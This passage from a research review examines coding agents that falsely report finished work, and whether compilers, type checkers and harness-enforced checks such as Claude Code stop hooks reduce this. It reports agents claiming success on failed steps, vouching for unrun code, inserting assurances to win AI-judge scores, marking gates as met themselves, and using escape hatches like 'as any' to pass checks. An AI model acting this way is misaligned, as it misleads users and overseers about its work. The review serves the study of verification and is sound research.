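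In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition and found a lower rate. They asked coding agents to build new AI agents from written requirements, extend existing ones or improve their scores. Their main comparison ran five models in the Codex harness: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. They compared the final reports from the building and score-improving tasks with the agent's actions, its files and the feedback it had received. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building tasks and 3 of 19 on score-improving tasks. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the task. Agents made that claim in 40 of the 61 reports and admitted partial completion or failure in the other 21.

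Despite the low rate of false reports, the agents averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on the building tasks, and 20 of the 50 runs scored zero. If an agent described only its own testing, Wang and colleagues did not count its report as false merely because the product failed on hidden cases. A report can therefore be accurate by their standard even when the product is useless.

In four of the six contradicted building reports, the agent vouched for code without ever having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both example cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. A binding check would have tested that claim by running the finished file.

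*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) includes the newest models. It tested nine models on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, with hidden tests after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 read a sample of 2,157 final reports without knowing which steps had passed. Among failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and named no shortcoming in 52%, named a specific problem but stopped anyway in 26%, cited the time limit in 3%, and left no final report in 19%.

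Hidden tests failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without reservation, compared with 65% of all steps, so a report of completion gave the user little information. The failure rate for these reportedly complete steps was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. The two Claude models pointed out a gap in their work in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%. The formula's assumption that agents report success whenever no check fails is therefore more accurate for some models than for others.

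Some of these failures involved working code. In the 18 projects about speeding up a library, a step failed unless the code ran faster than a reference solution, and 88.2% of the failures in those projects produced correct output but were too slow. An agent that reports completion in such a case may be overconfident even if its code has no bug.

### Proposed causes

Researchers most often suggest that models falsely report success because training rewards the appearance of finished work. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing account of one, the model can get the same reward with less work by producing the account. An attempt that discloses a gap might even score lower than one that hides it.

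Smyth and colleagues distinguish this from a second possibility. On easy training tasks, a model that reports finishing has nearly always finished, so training may not teach it the difference between finishing and saying it has. It could then learn to report completion whether or not it has finished, and the fault would appear only on harder or more tedious work. Unlike in the first account, the grader would have almost no false reports to reward during training, so better grading of the same easy tasks would not fix the fault.

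The evidence for either account is indirect. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, they gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This could mean the training was too narrow or OpenAI's explanation was incomplete. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the simulation more accurate.

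None of the studies of reporting described here trains the same model with different rewards and compares how often it falsely reports completion. Smyth and colleagues say such a test is beyond the scope of their work, Tang and colleagues suggest rewards as one possible explanation, and Yang and colleagues leave it to future experiments. In the real sessions, Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports.

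Some false reports may be honest mistakes. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined what agents claim in their reasoning as they repair code. The agents were wrong in 13.5% of their claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7% of their claims about how a fix would work, compared with 5.5% of their claims about what the task required. An agent that misunderstands its own fix can sincerely report that the fix works. Agents also misread evidence. In Gao's experiment with records of test results, 16 of 128 responses misstated the facts in the record.

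Only 11.3% of the faulty claims in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* referred to a wrong or nonexistent function, field or file. Most misdescribed what real code did. A type checker would miss many of these misunderstandings, though it can catch some, such as forgetting that a function may return nothing.

Two simpler explanations, lack of time and lack of context space, fit the evidence poorly. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In the reviewing tasks, every set of files fitted in the agent's context window.

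How much a compiler could help depends partly on why an agent reports false success. If the agent is honestly mistaken, a compiler error gives it information it lacked and a reason to keep working. If training has taught it to make its work look finished, an escape hatch may be the easiest way to get past the error. The harness would then need to restrict escape hatches as well as run the compiler.

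### No breakdown by language or type checker

None of these studies breaks down its main results on false reports by programming language or by whether the agent ran a type checker. Smyth and colleagues set reviewing tasks that require no compiling. The others include many programming tasks but pool the results.

Zeng and colleagues provide the closest evidence of what happens when code has to compile, because 59 of their 69 projects use C, C++, Rust, Java or Go. The other ten projects account for only 73 of the 574 steps. Even if all 73 had failed and ended in an unqualified report of completion, about 40% of the failed steps in the compiled languages would also have to have ended that way to produce the overall figure of 52%. So agents often wrongly report completion where code has to compile, even if some of that code was merely too slow. It is unknown whether they would do so more often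 without a compiler. In one of the Python projects, Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker that flagged 11 methods, and judged the errors acceptable.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares languages on a different outcome, the share of code changes that were fixes. In one company's code base, that share rose from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript and from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python when the company switched from Claude Opus to a GLM model running on its own machines. The paper attributes the smaller rise in TypeScript to the compiler exposing errors while the agent was still working. That is plausible, but the TypeScript and Python code did different jobs. The study also did not examine what the agents had reported, so the fixes may have followed honest warnings as well as false claims of success.

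Without a breakdown, these studies can't show whether false reports are rarer in Rust than in Python, or whether the 37% in SWE-chat would fall if more developers used type checkers. The pooled rates are consistent with checks preventing many false reports in some projects, having no effect, or making agents overconfident when the code passes.

The SWE-chat logs record which commands each agent ran, so a first comparison could sort the 435 reports by language and by whether a type checker ran after the last edit. With two groups of equal size, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. Developers also choose languages and tools to suit their projects, and careful developers may both run more checks and give clearer instructions. To separate the effect of the check from those differences, an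 experiment would have to give agents the same task with the check switched on and off.

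## Experiments that switch compiler and type-checker messages on and off

Four groups ran roughly this kind of experiment in 2026. Each compared agents that received messages from a compiler or type checker with agents that did not, all working in the same language. Using one language avoids the main difficulty in comparing languages such as Rust and Python, which is that models have seen different amounts of each and people write different programs in them. Two of the experiments used short single-file programs, and the other two used whole projects.

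All four groups measured whether the code compiled or worked. None counted false reports of success, but some of their results show how agents respond to an error message and when they give up.

### Programs that compile and programs that work

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, asked 16 models to write C programs for 699 tasks, ranging from printing a greeting to sorting algorithms and games. The tasks came from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same problems in many languages. Each model first had one attempt at each task without a compiler. In the other condition, a harness compiled the program with the gcc compiler. If that failed, the harness returned the error message and the faulty code to the model and asked for a corrected version. The model had up to five attempts, including the first.

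Every model produced more programs that compiled. The smallest gain was 5.3 percentage points, for a Gemma 3 model, and the largest was 79.4 points, for a small Qwen 3 model that went from 18.0% to 97.4%. Llama 3.3, the largest model in the experiment, went from 92.0% to 99.9%, so it failed on one task out of 699. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds of correction.

Some of the improvement probably came from having more attempts. The models without a compiler got only one, and Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge that giving them five would have been a better design. The Qwen 3 result in particular doesn't look like repair, because its first and second answers differed by 338 lines on average and had almost no wording in common, whereas most models changed fewer than 30 lines. In many of the failures, models wrote Python instead of C or described a program without writing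 one, and a plain request to try again might have fixed some of those.

On the tasks where the compiler helped most, the number of failed programs fell from 948 to 334. Syntax errors fell by about 75%, undefined references, such as calls to functions that do not exist, by 87%, and programs in the wrong language by only 44%. Kjellberg and colleagues chose these tasks because their results had improved, so the percentages overstate the effect on the whole set. They suggest that the compiler helps most when its message translates directly into a repair, which seems right. None of their six failure categories covered type errors. C is statically typed, but its compilers let many type mismatches through, so the experiment is better evidence about compilers than about types.

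The evidence is also mostly about whether programs compile. The researchers scored each program by how closely it resembled a published solution, rather than by running it against tests, and for most models the scores hardly changed. They did check the programs for three tasks by hand. One task was to imitate the file-listing command `ls`, and the other two were to simulate well-known probability puzzles. With 16 models, that makes 48 programs in each condition.

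| Result of the hand check | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

Programs that failed to compile or crashed counted as incorrect. With the compiler, there were 12 fewer incorrect programs and 8 more partly correct ones, which ran but lacked something crucial. There were only 4 more correct programs, a difference that Kjellberg and colleagues do not consider significant. Llama 3.3, which had compiled nearly everything, got one of the three tasks fully right.

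Users are most likely to accept a program by mistake when it is partly correct. If each model had reported success whenever its program ran and admitted failure otherwise, the compiler would have increased true reports of success from 12 to 16 and false ones from 10 to 18. These figures leave aside any programs that ran without attempting the task. Three tasks are far too few to establish a rate, but they show how a compiler could increase false success while also improving the code. It turns obvious failures into programs that look finished, and the errors in them go unnoticed unless something else tests them.

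### Type errors in increasing detail

In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) did test the programs, and varied how much information the model received about a type error. They used Shplait, a statically typed teaching language. Unusually, it can run a program with the type checker off and still stop safely when a value has the wrong type, which the experiment required. Few people write Shplait, so the harness gave the model the language's documentation.

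The researchers started with ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines, including a balanced search tree, a shortest-path algorithm and a small interpreter. They made six copies of each program and put one type error in each copy. One copy, for example, subtracts a tree instead of the tree's height.

Each error also had to make at least five tests fail. Krishnamurthi and Flatt added this requirement after an earlier version of the experiment, in which some agents made meaningless edits that passed because no test ran the code they had changed. If the checker reports that an expression should be a number, an agent can replace the whole expression with 42 and the types will be correct.

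A model received each faulty program with one of four kinds of feedback:

- **Tests only.** The type checker was off, and the model saw the failing tests with their expected and actual results.
- **Minimal type error.** The model saw the two types that conflicted, such as `Int vs. Listof(Int)` for a number and a list of numbers. It usually got no location, though a bug in the experiment sometimes added one.
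- **Type error with location.** The message added the place where the checker had noticed the conflict, as an ordinary compiler would.
- **Full type error.** The message listed all the expressions that the checker had connected with the conflict.

The extra detail could matter because Shplait infers most types from how the code uses each value, so the checker may notice a conflict far from the mistake that caused it. In 21 of the 60 faulty programs, it reported the wrong line, and in one case it was off by 44 lines. With each of the three kinds of type error, the model also got test results once the types were correct, so the experiment compares tests alone with tests plus a type checker.

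The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, in an open-source harness called aider. It ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,400 trials. A trial ended when the program passed, ten minutes ran out, the model used up its three retries, or the model replied without making an edit.

| Outcome (% of trials) | Tests only | Minimal type error | Type error with location | Full type error |
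|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the program | 33.5 | 41.7 | 47.8 | 52.8 |
| Used up its retries | 36.2 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Edited, then quit unfinished | 11.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Made no usable edit | 11.7 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Ran out of time | 7.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Success rose with each increase in detail, and chance is very unlikely to explain the overall trend (p = 0.00000003). But the trend did not hold for every fault. In one version of the search tree, the code used `cons`, which puts one item at the front of a list, where it needed `append`, which joins two lists. The model repaired this in eight of ten runs with tests only and in two of ten with the full type error. The tests were unusually informative for this fault. One expected `[5]` and got `[[], 5]`, which almost reveals the mistake, while the full type error listed nine expressions.

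When the model repaired a program, it nearly always succeeded on its first edit. The median number of turns was one with every kind of feedback, and the mean was never above 1.3. The type errors therefore helped by giving the model a better idea of what to change first, not by keeping it at the task for longer. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that a type error points to the cause of a fault, whereas a failed test shows a symptom from which the model has to reason backward.

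This is a different benefit from the one that Szoke and Encore describe, in which an agent repeatedly revises its code in response to errors. Later rounds did fix many programs in the C experiment, but a program only had to compile to count as a success. In the Shplait experiment, where the program also had to work, more than a third of trials, whatever feedback the model got, used up their retries and failed.

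The conditions were close to ideal for a type checker, because types could reveal every fault and the harness always ran the checker (t and r in the earlier formula were both 1). Even so, the best feedback led to a repair in only about half of the trials. Switching off the checker to compare it with tests alone removed the type information but also changed the form of the first message. Krishnamurthi and Flatt say they can't separate these two effects, and they call the whole study very preliminary.

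### Agents that quit unfinished

Sometimes the model made an edit that didn't work and then replied without making another, which ended the trial. This happened in 11.3% of trials with tests only and 1.0% to 2.7% of trials with a type error. More frequent failure with tests only doesn't fully explain the difference, because even among failed trials, 17% ended this way with tests only, compared with 2% to 5% with type errors.

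This is the closest any of the four experiments comes to measuring whether a type checker keeps an agent working. It doesn't measure false reports, although it appears to support the claim. The researchers did not classify these last replies, which may have claimed success, admitted defeat or asked for help. The model also had good reason to continue, because the harness had just shown it that tests were failing. If type errors made a difference here, it was by making the model less likely to stop than failed tests did.

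The instructions may have caused part of the difference. The prompt said that the program contained a type error and asked for the smallest change that would fix it. It also said that a message beginning "TESTS FAILED" meant the code had passed the type checker, which was untrue when the checker was off. The prompt asked for passing tests as well, but a model that relied on this explanation might have treated the type error as fixed and the remaining failures as outside its task. Krishnamurthi and Flatt used the same prompt in every trial because even small changes in wording could have affected the results.

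The gap disappeared in a repeat of the 2,400 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It repaired 92.8% of the programs with tests only and 95.7% with the full type error. It quit before finishing in 0.7% of trials with tests only and in at most 0.2% with type errors. It failed so rarely that there was hardly any room for type errors to help.

The researchers then made the task harder by replacing every name in the programs with a meaningless one, so that `avl_height` became `aj`. Haiku's success rate fell to 62.8% with tests only and 69.7% with the full type error. With a minimal type error it was 54.0%, worse than with no type error. Although Haiku now failed in at least 30% of trials, it still rarely quit, doing so in 1.8% of trials with tests only and 1.5% to 2.3% with type errors. The high rate of quitting in the first experiment therefore looks like a weakness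 of one small model, perhaps made worse by the prompt. If stronger models behave like Haiku, types will do little to stop them from quitting when a harness already returns every failed test.

### How often a clean type check meant a working program

Another result of the Shplait experiment seems to support Brockman's remark that Rust code is roughly correct if it compiles. In the trials with a type checker, 872 of Qwen2.5-Coder's final programs passed the checker, and 854 of those (97.9%) also passed every test.

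Each of these programs was correct until the researchers added one type error, so an agent that undid the error restored a working program. Krishnamurthi and Flatt note this and say the figure may reflect how they built the faulty programs more than anything about typed languages.

The count may also be incomplete. The number of programs that passed the checker but failed tests, 18, is the same as the number of typed trials that ran out of time with failing tests. About 800 other typed trials ended in failure after the model had edited the program. Either all of those programs still had a type error, or the count excludes them, in which case the true share could be much lower than 97.9%.

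In the C experiment, where the model had to write the whole program, 16 of the 34 hand-checked programs that ran and made a real attempt at the task were correct. Many of the apps in *OpenHarmony Bench* also compiled but did not work. A clean type check is therefore good evidence that a program works when its only fault was a type error, but much weaker evidence when an agent has written new code.

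### Type checkers in whole projects

Real projects have more than one fault, and the task is usually something other than fixing a type error. Two teams tested type checkers under these conditions, and both had a commercial interest in the results.

The first team builds Pyrefly, a Python type checker, at Meta. In Pyrefly's *Talk* at a 2026 Python conference, the team described giving agents the same tasks with and without a type checker and using tests to judge the results. One set of tasks came from Meta's own code, most of which has types. With the type checker, the success rate on these tasks rose from 79.6% to 83.9%, and the agents took 21% fewer steps and 14% less time, according to the *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap*. The type checker brought no meaningful improvement on the other set, SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of problems from open-source Python projects such as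 Django and Matplotlib, many of which are old and have few types.

Pyrefly's developers conclude that type checking helps an agent only when the code is well typed. This is plausible, but the difference in results could also be partly due to the models and type checkers. The agents working on Meta's code used Claude Opus and an older type checker called Pyre, while those on the public tasks used Pyrefly with either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.3. The team would like to repeat the experiment on well-typed open-source projects, which would be a more direct test.

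The gain is also uncertain. The transcript of the talk doesn't state the number of tasks or the margin of error. If each condition had 500 separate runs, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points, slightly more than the gain of 4.3.

If the gain is real, it fits the Shplait result. A checker that helped mainly by stopping agents from finishing too early should make their runs longer. These runs got shorter on average, and the team saw less exploration. The checker may have prolonged some runs, but it seems to have helped mainly by giving the agents better direction.

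The second team, Nazarova's Ruby consultancy Evil Martians, built one Ruby on Rails web application in three versions: plain Ruby, Ruby with types for the Sorbet checker, and Ruby with types in RBS, a format that keeps them in separate files. Over 104 runs, agents solved 58% of the tasks in plain Ruby and 57% to 61% in the typed versions. The agents ran the type checker when told to, so the similar rates can't be explained by agents skipping it.

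Evil Martians' interest is the opposite of Meta's, because the firm sells its knowledge of a dynamically typed language. The Rails Foundation also commissioned it to build a benchmark of coding agents for Rails, according to the foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026). The firm has published all of its runs and scripts, so others can check them.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Evil Martians experiment was small. If Evil Martians divided the 104 runs evenly, each version had about 35, and the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be more than 20 percentage points. The experiment could have missed a gain several times as large as the one in Meta's code. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from types, at least in Rails, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Rails also creates many methods at runtime, which makes static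 checking harder and may have lowered the share of faults that the types could reveal.

The experiments also had mixed results on time. The type tools took up 20% to 28% of the agents' time in the Rails application. Endoh also found typed setups slower in a benchmark of small programs, though InfoQ (2026) describes the benchmark as measuring cost and speed but not quality. In Meta's code, the agents with a checker finished sooner. In the Shplait experiment, type errors shortened the average trial with Qwen2.5-Coder from 209 seconds to between 133 and 143, but lengthened it with Haiku from 58 seconds to about 73. Running a checker always takes time, so it saves time overall only if it spares the agent a longer search.

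### Errors that distract, and when to show them

On the public Python tasks, agents sometimes fixed type errors in neighboring code instead of the bug they had been given. They repaired imports, missing attributes and mismatched function signatures until the type checker reported no errors. An agent can therefore respond to every error and get no closer to finishing its task. This problem should be worst in old projects, which often contain hundreds of unfixed type errors unrelated to the current bug.

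Claude fixed whatever errors it saw, so irrelevant ones often distracted it from its task. GPT Codex stayed focused on its task and tended to leave type errors alone unless the harness pushed it to address them. The Pyrefly team expect these habits to change as models improve, and suggest that developers experiment with filtering the errors before the model sees them.

Telling a model that it had a type checker was usually not enough to make it use the checker. The team therefore wrote their own simple agent to control when the checker ran and how the model got the results. They found that the timing and delivery mattered at least as much as the errors themselves. Running the checker after every edit and returning the result as a separate message worked best. The models gave the errors less attention when the harness attached them to its confirmation that an edit had succeeded.

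Messages reporting that the checker had examined a number of files and found no errors also helped the agent stay on course. Without regular feedback, agents fell into what the team call "search spirals", verifying things again after each edit. Avoiding these spirals could account for part of the reduction in steps. A passing check therefore influences what an agent does next, an effect the earlier formula did not include. The team did not report whether the added confidence led any agents to stop too early.

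### Whether the agents were free to stop

The C experiment doesn't measure when an agent would choose to stop, because the harness ended each run when the program compiled or after five attempts. Its high compilation rates show what models can do when a harness makes them keep trying. The rates might be much lower for an agent that could decide a failed build was good enough.

The figures from Meta and Evil Martians have a different limitation, which is that they only measure how often agents solved their tasks. A type checker could have made the agents' reports on failed runs more or less honest without changing the solve rates. It may be possible to check this in the runs Evil Martians published, but only about 44 of the 104 failed, or roughly 15 for each version of the application.

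In the Shplait experiment the model could quit, and the researchers counted how often it did. But aider automatically sent back the test results after every edit, whereas agents in everyday use often have to request a check. None of the four experiments compared an agent that must compile its code with one that can skip compiling.

When the Pyrefly team ran the type checker only once, at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything, presumably because they had already settled on their answer. The talk does not say how many runs this involved or how the harness presented the errors. Still, the result is some evidence against the argument that a failed check keeps an agent working, because the errors appeared just as the agent was about to finish. The result may not apply to a check that the agent must pass before finishing, and Pyrefly's own setup guide recommends a hook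 at the end of the run for models that don't check their work reliably.

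## Experiments that change when and how a check reaches the model

When Pyrefly's developers showed models their type errors only at the end of a task, the models ignored them. A harness can make checks harder to ignore. With an optional check, the agent chooses whether to run the compiler or tests. With a pushed check, the harness runs them at set moments, such as after every edit, and automatically adds the output to the conversation. A binding check must pass before the run can count as finished.

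In the shop's TypeScript program, an agent that missed the line with `user.email` could dismiss a pushed error as unrelated and stop. If the check were binding, the agent would have to remove the error before stopping, though it could do so with `as any` instead of a real fix. In the earlier formula, pushing a check brings r close to 1, and making it binding also keeps the agent from stopping while an error it has seen remains. Neither changes t, the share of defects that types can reveal.

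Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that agents left to themselves ran a recognizable checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns, before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent that edits five files in five turns and then compiles once would score 20% on this measure, so the share of runs that include some check must be higher.

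### A loop that refuses to finish

A binding check needs only a few lines in the harness:

```
while budget remains:
    reply = ask_model(conversation)
    conversation += reply
    if reply requests a tool:
        conversation += run_tool(reply)
        continue
    result = run_compiler_and_tests()     # the model wants to stop
    if result passed:
        return "finished", reply, result
    conversation += result.errors         # refuse, and say why

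result = run_compiler_and_tests()
return "stopped at the limit", result
```

The last two lines matter because some agents will never pass the checks. When the budget runs out, the harness should run the checks once more and report the result, without relying on the model's account. It shouldn't assume that the code is broken. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), 22 of the 81 runs that hit a 20-minute limit had code that passed the evaluators' tests. The harness should still label such runs differently from finished ones, since code can pass its tests halfway through a task.

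The harness must also run the check itself, after the last edit. *IACDM* (2026) describes a method for developing software with AI. In the method's first versions, the harness refused to move on until certain conditions were met, but the agent recorded whether it had met them, so it could pass just by marking them as met. In the later design, a separate process watches the tests run and records a pass, and the agent has no tool for writing that record. An agent with file system access could still edit the file that holds it.

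*SemaPLC* (2026) presents a harness for code that controls industrial machines. After any edit, earlier passes no longer count, so the agent can't test one version and deliver another. The harness also compares the agent's claims with a log of the commands it ran, and relabels an unsupported claim of success as "unchecked". Few of the methods described here change the agent's report as well as its code.

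Even a check that the agent can't skip may become less reliable as the project changes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes stale checks, which start rejecting good work and draw complaints, from hollow checks, which start accepting bad work without anyone editing the check or noticing the change. The paper predicts that hollow checks are the more common problem, but only proposes an experiment to test this. A type checker could become hollow if agents kept adding `any` to a project, because each `any` leaves less code for the checker to check.

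### Stop hooks in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents ways to build both pushed and binding checks. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after a tool call succeeds and can place a message next to the result, where Pyrefly's developers found that models paid errors less attention. A `Stop` hook runs when the agent has finished responding. If the hook's script ends with exit code 2, Claude Code keeps the agent working and passes on whatever the script wrote to its error output. In a Rust project, the core of such a script could be:

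```bash
if ! output=$(cargo test 2>&1); then
  echo "$output" >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

The command `cargo test` compiles the project before testing it, so this covers both kinds of check.

Whether such a hook can block the agent depends on its exit code and settings. Test programs commonly signal failure with exit code 1, but on most events Claude Code treats any code other than 0 and 2 as a fault in the hook and lets the action go ahead. A developer who enters a test command directly as a `Stop` hook may therefore see an error notice while the agent stops with failing tests. The `onFailure` setting can make such failures block the action.

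Claude Code lets a stop hook keep the agent's turn from ending, but after the hook has refused eight times in a row, it overrides the hook and ends the turn with a warning. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a short guide for practitioners, therefore slightly overstates the hook's effect when it describes the turn as unable to end until the test passes. The count restarts whenever the agent calls a tool, so the override mainly affects an agent that keeps replying without doing anything. Users can raise the limit. Anthropic also advises developers whose hooks hit the limit to have the script check whether it has already caused a continuation and, if so, exit early. If a hook follows this advice literally, it refuses once and then lets the agent stop, even if the tests still fail.

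Stop hooks run every time the agent finishes a reply, even if it has only answered a question, so a hook that runs a slow test suite can become a nuisance. They don't run if the user interrupts the agent or the connection to the model fails.

Anthropic also offers hooks in which a second model decides whether the agent may stop. In one version, the second model only reads the hook's input. In another, which is still experimental, it can also inspect files and run commands. These hooks can check requirements that no test covers, but the check again depends on a model's judgment.

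A stop hook does more to correct the code than the agent's report. It runs after the agent has written its closing message, so a user who is watching may see a claim of success followed by more work. The harness passes that message to the hook, and a developer could write a script that compares it with the test results. If the hook only runs the tests, the agent can stop once they pass, even if its message also falsely claims that it updated the documentation.

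### Whether refusing to finish improves the work

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of binding checks. It describes a harness for small models that run on a personal computer, which often stop before they have produced the required files. When the model claims to be done, the harness runs checks on the working directory and rejects the claim if they fail. Across 162 runs on 18 tasks, switching off five of the six completion checks lowered the average score for the finished files by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Asking for the checks in the task text instead of enforcing them did not close the gap.

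The tasks included office work and research as well as code, and the models were far weaker than those most developers use. Wang and Huang scored the files and did not score whether the agents' claims were true. Still, a harness that rejects false claims of completion must stop some of them from ending a run.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven larger models on selected tasks from two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and compared 17 ways of getting an agent to verify its work. Some of these were "completion gates", which took effect when the agent tried to finish. The harness either prompted the agent to check its work or rejected its attempt to finish, but it left the checking to the agent, so the gates were not binding checks.

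| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, in the system prompt | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Reminders during the run | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 |
| Gate that asks for a check | 0.7 to 4.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 |
| Gate that rejects completion | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 |

The gates that rejected completion raised costs by 48% to 76%. Having a separate model run its own checks and report its findings worked at least as well on average and raised costs by at most 25%. One plausible reason is that a rejection without an explanation makes the agent search for a fault that may not exist, whereas a reviewer can point to one. Extra checking can also make an agent fail. In one task, an agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test, lost a component it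 needed, and failed. The same model had passed without the instruction.

### What a rejection should contain

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, studied the content of rejections directly. In their harness, VeriHarness, the model proposes an answer and a code validator decides whether to accept it, regardless of the model's own opinion. If the answer is rejected, the model gets some feedback and tries again, with a limit of four calls.

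The tasks were 50 text games, not programming problems. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest, and the model had to write a plan of up to four commands that won the game. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. Ray and Goyal varied the feedback the model received after such a failure.

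| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The validator's original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Labeled fields with the location and the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in labeled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

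Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid alternatives, and the format made almost no difference. Doubling the limit from four calls to eight, tested on 15 of the games with the original error message, did not help either model win more of them. A binding check that only repeats "tests failed" could use up an agent's budget in the same way. Anthropic's own example of a hook that blocks completion comes close to this, because it sends the model an instruction to fix the failing tests but not the output that identifies them.

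Compilers can sometimes list alternatives, as Rust does when it suggests an existing field after the agent uses one that doesn't exist. They usually can't do this for a faulty calculation or a badly organized program, which could be repaired in too many ways to list. The gain will probably be smaller in programming than in the game, where a list of at most a dozen commands left the model much less to work out.

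The code controlled acceptance in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how much that control added. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 small programming tasks, each with one visible test. All 15 first answers passed their visible tests, so the harness accepted them, but one failed the full set of hidden tests. The harness had certified a false success, and the model never got a chance to repair it because the visible test had found no error.

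### Constraining the types while the model writes

All the checks so far run only after the model has written something complete. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent type errors as the model writes. A language model produces code in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In this method, a program picks a token according to those probabilities and checks whether the code so far could still be completed without a type error. If it couldn't, the program sets that token's probability to zero and picks again.

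The hard part is judging unfinished code, which an ordinary type checker would reject. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` holds a number but `parseInt` requires text. The method tracks the types of all variables and searches for operations that produce text from a number. It finds `.toString()`, so the model may continue with a period but may not close the bracket.

Mündler and colleagues produced the 94% figure that GitHub cited in favor of typed languages. They had six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, write TypeScript for short exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

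The 94% counts only compilation errors, so the paper's tables give a better idea of how much the compiler could catch. When the models wrote programs from a description, about 21% of the failed programs didn't compile, and the other 79% compiled but failed their tests. When the models translated Python into TypeScript, about 56% of the failed programs didn't compile, perhaps because the models carried over Python habits that TypeScript forbids. The formula's t may therefore vary a great deal with the task, even with the same language and models.

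Constraining the types cut compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP when the models wrote programs from a description. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5%. With Gemma 2 27B, for instance, the share of correct HumanEval programs rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. When the models repaired code that didn't compile, the number of correct programs rose by 37%, from a low baseline. Part of these gains may come from a second attempt, since the researchers kept any program that compiled without constraints and regenerated the rest with them.

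Some programs still didn't compile because the model never finished them. In one, CodeLlama tried to sort a single number. The method blocked this and steered the model to `.toString()`. CodeLlama then kept adding operations until it reached the output limit.

Type-constrained decoding changes only the code. The model gets no error message to investigate, ignore or mention in a report. Results from this method therefore can't support the argument that errors keep an agent working, although the method can reduce the number of errors an agent has to fix. It also needs the model's full token probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't expose.

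### Compiling unfinished code

Several of the same researchers later found a way to give the model an explanation as well. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, run the ordinary Rust compiler on code that the model is still writing. Suppose the model has got this far:

```rust
fn label(order: &mut String) -> String {
    let id = &order[..8];
    order.clear();
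    let shown = id.
```

The variable `id` refers to the first eight characters of `order`, and the next line empties `order`. Rust forbids using `id` after that, so no continuation of the last line can be valid. But the compiler can't report this yet, because it would stop at the unfinished line. The method therefore makes a temporary copy and "seals" it:

```rust
fn label(order: &mut String) -> String {
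    let id = &order[..8];
    order.clear();
    &id;
    hole()
}
```

Here `hole()` is a placeholder that fits any type. Because the copy is complete, the compiler can check it and reports the conflict between the second and third lines. The harness interrupts the model, shows it the unfinished code with the error, and has it start again. The method ignores errors that later code might resolve, such as a call to a function that the model hasn't written yet.

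The researchers tested seven models on two tasks in which Rust errors are common: translating difficult C libraries into Rust, and using libraries that had changed since the models were trained. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of the programs failed to compile. Ordinary feedback after each complete attempt cut this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during generation cut it to 13.1%. The combination also produced the largest number of correct programs in 11 of the 14 pairings of model and task.

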